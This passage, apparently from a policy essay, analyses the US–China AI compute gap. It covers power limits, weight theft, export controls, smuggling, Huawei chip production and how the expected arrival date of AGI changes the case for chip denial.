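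Chips also need electricity. Dunnmon and colleagues express a country's deployed intelligence, which they call gross domestic intelligence or GDI, as

GDI = intelligence per watt × min(power available, power the chips can use).

The second factor is the smaller of two quantities, the power a country's chips could use and the power available for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips could use 40 gigawatts but only 30 are available, while Chinese chips could use 10 and 50 are available. If both countries' chips were equally efficient, the American advantage would be 3 to 1, instead of the 4 to 1 it would be with enough power for every chip. If Chinese chips got half as much intelligence from each watt, it would be 6 to 1. Dunnmon and colleagues think that China is short of chips and that the United States is increasingly short of power, because of slow permits and long waits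 for grid connections.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) also stress this delay in *The Compute Coalition*. In their financial model, starting a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The compute ratio should therefore count only chips that are running.

Dunnmon and colleagues propose getting around the power shortage by using the AI chips in people's laptops and phones, which they think could add 30–40% to American inference capacity. In one study, small models on such devices correctly answered 88.7% of simple chat and reasoning questions. But a frontier model is far too large for a laptop, and answering simple questions isn't the kind of work people expect AGI to do. The main benefit would be indirect, since each question answered on a laptop frees some data center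 capacity for harder work.

### What a thief still lacks

In the 9-to-1 example, stealing the leader's weights raises China's output from 0.25 to between 2.25 and 4.5, a gain of 9 to 18 times. To gain as much by training and running its own model, China would need three to more than four times as much compute. The United States still produces at least 4.5 times as much as China after the theft, because China has no more chips than before.

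The thief may also pay more than the owner to run each instance of the model. If the owner designed it for racks of Blackwells, the thief's engineers would have to adapt it to H20s or Ascends, possibly without the owner's software for serving it efficiently. Forethought adds that, with heavy inference scaling, using the model as widely as its owner does would cost the thief much more than it saved by not training the model.

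A thief who steals the leading model still has less compute than the leader for developing a successor, so it starts level and then falls behind again unless it can keep stealing. In *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model and gets to within about two months of the frontier, but a lack of compute then slows its progress. This is a scenario rather than evidence, though it follows from the same reasoning.

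A country that stole AGI would need far more chips to run it throughout its economy than to search a rival's power grid for vulnerabilities. The search might need only a few thousand instances, and China already has enough chips for that.

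## How the expected date of AGI changes the case

The effect of denying a rival chips depends on how soon AGI arrives, because methods, chips and chip factories spread at very different speeds. A new method can reach a rival within months, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. A domestic chip industry takes far longer to build, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

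A country's stock of chips changes at a speed somewhere in between. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70% of today's capacity is less than a year old. If a country lost all access to new chips while its rival's stock kept growing this fast, the ratio of the rival's stock to its own would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months, 3.3 in a year and 11 in two years.

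Those factors are upper limits, because some chips always get through and growth may slow. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the total stock can't grow faster than sales for long. Stopping chip sales six months before AGI would therefore widen the gap less than twofold, however much compute matters, while stopping them two years before could widen it several-fold. Rented chips are an exception, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day.

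### Estimates of the compute gap

Rhodium Group's December 2026 note compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its loose scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1.

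| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Under the strict policy, the gap in 2030 depends mostly on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is more likely than either one alone, partly because the US government worries about Chinese retaliation.

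Other estimates range from 3 to 1 to more than 100 to 1, mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, projected for the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Installed American compute and all compute available to Chinese firms | 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Compute of the chips Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | about 25 to 1 |
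| Institute for Progress (IFP) | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 to 1 |
| Feith, using IFP estimates | American and Huawei production in 2026 | 43 to 111 to 1 |

A count of chips understates the gap because Chinese buyers got slower ones. Harithas's count for CSIS put China's total at 4.6 million chips, about 1.9 million of them H20s or similar models. 1.9 million H20s can do about as much arithmetic per second as 285,000 H100s. The count left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

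Production figures, by contrast, exaggerate the difference in what the two countries can use today, because they leave out the chips China already owns and those it imports, smuggles or rents. They are a better guide to what would happen if China had to rely on its own factories. Even then, the figures depend heavily on number format. IFP's range runs from 21 to 49 because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones.

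ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute. China has reasons to hide it. Harithas suggests that China could disguise large clusters by putting them beside aluminium smelters, which use enormous amounts of electricity, and that Washington might learn of a major Chinese advance one or two years late.

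Outsiders can still learn a fair amount from satellites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could draw. They based the estimate on how much heat the buildings could remove, given the size and number of their cooling units. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were already running.

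Cottier and Bye then inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed probably match or slightly exceed this. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Huawei site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

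### Where China gets its compute

Legal imports made up more than half of China's chips in Harithas's count. They could become important again because rules announced in January 2026 could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s, according to TIME. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so 890,000 of them would roughly match Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. But Beijing has reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from using H200s, and none had arrived by April.

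Much of China's AI chip production depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About 510,000 will use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The other 750,000 will use slower ordinary memory, which is good enough for processing prompts but less suitable for generating answers.

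The stockpile began as about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Some of the processors in Huawei's chips also came from abroad. In 2024, Huawei used a front company to get about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC. The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that these wafers yielded about 2 million dies, fewer than RAND's figure of 3 million. Huawei's newer chips rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

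Smuggling may have supplied China with more compute than Huawei makes in a year. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of a server use roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run more than a million of them. One smuggling ring reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers and sent them to China through Malaysia.

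Rented compute is hard to count because the chips never enter China. The November 2026 rule targets it, and in the same month the US government and American labs also acted against smuggling and distillation (Parekh 2026, *AI*). If these efforts work, China will lose access to American methods and chips at about the same time.

Export controls explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If those companies had spent the same money without them, a gap of 5 to 1 would have been about 3 to 1.

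Chinese companies also have less to spend. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Not every Chinese lab is short of money, though. DeepSeek has blamed chip bans, rather than a lack of money, for holding it back.

### The case for chips mattering more if AGI comes soon

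Advocates of strict controls argue that the United States' lead in chips can decide the outcome only for a short time. In three of Rhodium Group's four scenarios, that lead is larger in 2027 than in 2030. In the fourth, which combines strict enforcement with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking, the lead keeps growing and the United States loses nothing by waiting.

If AGI arrives by 2028, new Chinese factories will have little time to add to China's stock of chips. Epoch AI projects that even smuggling in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply to Huawei would raise the company's 2028 output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. China would depend mainly on foreign chips and chips it already had. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI after using American compute to build their position.

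Automated research makes the timing more important. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so doubling the compute gap would increase the leader's speed advantage by about 40%. In the earlier example of a software-only explosion, the leader needed six months and the follower about 11. With twice the gap, the follower would need about 16 months. Those extra five months would matter much more during such an explosion than in an ordinary year of AI development.

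This calculation assumes that a wider gap between the countries means a wider gap between their best labs. China could protect its leading lab by taking chips away from others, at least for a while. The argument also holds only if controls take effect in time. Amodei warned in September 2026 of dangerous capabilities within six to twelve months. If AGI came that soon, even an immediate, perfectly effective ban on new chips could widen the gap at most about threefold by then.

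### The case for chips mattering less if AGI comes soon

Most of Anthropic's final training runs in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and China may already have enough chips for a run of that size. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier, the Horinger site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks, or nine weeks if its size is at the bottom of Cottier and Bye's range. Colossus 2 would need about two days. The extra weeks hardly matter if China is several months behind for other reasons.

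A lab can own Chinese chips and still be unable to train on them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs.

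If Ascend chips ran at only half the assumed speed, Horinger would still finish in about two months. China also has Nvidia chips, whose software its labs know well. It could therefore probably complete a final run of 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold also falls every year. If a model takes C₀ FLOP to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then matching it after t years takes

C = C₀ / a^t.

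If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The two-year figure is less than the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1. The roughly 2,000 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 in two months could complete that training run in about seven weeks. If the compute needed fell 2.8-fold each year instead, it would take a little over three years to reach R1's level.

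All of this assumes that the follower gets the leader's methods as soon as the leader does. If the methods arrive six months late, the follower needs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, which is still a small training run by 2026 standards.

The follower would need more compute if methods stopped spreading. Suppose it has a tenth of the leader's experiment compute, which by Greenblatt's formula gives it 35% of the leader's research speed. If the leader gains sixfold a year, the follower then gains about 1.9-fold. After two years of working alone, the follower would need almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as if it could copy all the leader's methods. Horinger could still perform that much computation in less than nine days, but a small company with a few thousand chips could not do it quickly.

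Secrecy makes the final run more expensive, but China could still do it. Secrecy has a larger effect on how many experiments China, as the follower, has to run.

The falling threshold applies to a fixed level of capability. By the time a rival can match today's best model with R1's compute, the leader will have a better one. The calculation is therefore more worrying if AGI is a line that each country crosses once than if the size of the lead decides everything. If AGI would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, a year later it would take 1.7 × 10^26, which Horinger could finish in seven weeks. A shortage of chips for the final run would then delay China by about a year.

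Harithas forecasts that concentrating chips in one lab will stop working once a single training run needs millions of them. If that is right, chip denial would restrict China's final training runs more in 2030 than in 2027. But Harithas extrapolated from the growth of training clusters, and Anthropic's small runs suggest that a lab can advance the frontier without following that trend.

### Self-reliance and a late AGI

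Huang and others argue that restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance. This argument becomes stronger the longer AGI takes, because China could close the gap before the United States had benefited from its lead. The United States would then face a rival that had plenty of chips and whose supply it could no longer restrict.

Some evidence suggests that the controls have pushed China in this direction. In early 2025, overall Chinese investment in chips fell slightly, but spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%, according to The Cipher Brief. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

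The controls also give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have. Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its software and its next chips. Nvidia's software improved through the same kind of feedback from American labs. Epoch AI thinks this could let Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest, though the process has barely started and Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia when they can get it.

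Huawei may also be able to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* argues that this is why Huang's warning deserves attention. Huawei planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But distant chips in such a large system have to share links, and Huawei doesn't publish the figures that would show how much this slows them down.

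The main weakness of the self-reliance argument is that Beijing would probably have pursued self-reliance without the chip controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate of more than $150 billion in Chinese government support starts in 2014, eight years before the controls. Beijing's reluctance to let state-linked firms buy H200s also suggests that American sales would not keep China dependent for long.

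The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. Beijing can also keep up demand for Chinese chips by telling public bodies to buy them. On this view, selling chips to China gives it more compute now without slowing its chip industry much.

Forecasts of Chinese chip production differ widely. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips that year. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that Ren's target might be achievable for simpler components but was not credible for leading-edge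 chips.

These forecasts partly measure different things, because a country could make all its own AI chips and still have far too few. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The gap could therefore shrink a great deal by 2030 without closing.

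Even if Huang is right that strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and a loose policy prevents it, Rhodium Group's projections imply that strict controls give the United States a larger lead until about 2030. The lead in 2027 is 12 to 1 under strict controls and 7 to 1 under loose ones, and in 2030 it is 5 to 1 under both. After that, China's faster-growing chip industry would start to make the lead smaller under strict controls than under a loose policy.

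If Beijing would push for self-reliance under either policy, the comparison is less favourable to Huang. With fast growth in both cases, the gap in 2030 is 5 to 1 under strict controls and 3 to 1 under loose ones. These are one firm's rounded projections, so the projected break-even date could easily be wrong by a few years.

The prospects after 2030 are much less certain. James Sanders of CNAS thinks China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Huawei plans to start stacking processor layers in its AI chips in 2030, which would partly make up for its lack of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also points to China's protected home market and huge production capacity, which no single Western country can match.

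Controls on those machines take longer to have an effect than controls on chips. Denying China finished chips reduces its compute at once, and may increase demand for Huawei's. Denying it the machines has little effect on its compute this year, but limits how many good chips Huawei can make for years afterwards. Sanders regards access to the machines as the fundamental constraint on Chinese chip production. Much of the self-reliance argument is therefore about chip sales, and it is a weaker objection to controls on the equipment China needs to make its own chips.

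### Where chips bind, by date and use

The table takes "soon" to mean by about 2028 and "later" to mean after 2030.

| Use of compute | If AGI comes soon | If AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chips probably don't bind. A single large Chinese site can finish 10^26 FLOP in weeks if its software works. | Chips bind if runs grow to millions of chips. Otherwise better methods and a larger stock make the run easier for China. |
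| Experiments and automated research | Chips bind most strongly here. China can't expand its stock quickly, and more chips mean faster research. | Chips still bind if Chinese production grows slowly. Fast growth weakens the constraint but probably doesn't remove it by 2030. |
| Running the finished model | Chips bind for use throughout the economy, but not for a few concentrated projects such as cyberattacks. | The constraint depends largely on how much high-bandwidth memory China can make, and on whether it can still import or rent chips. |
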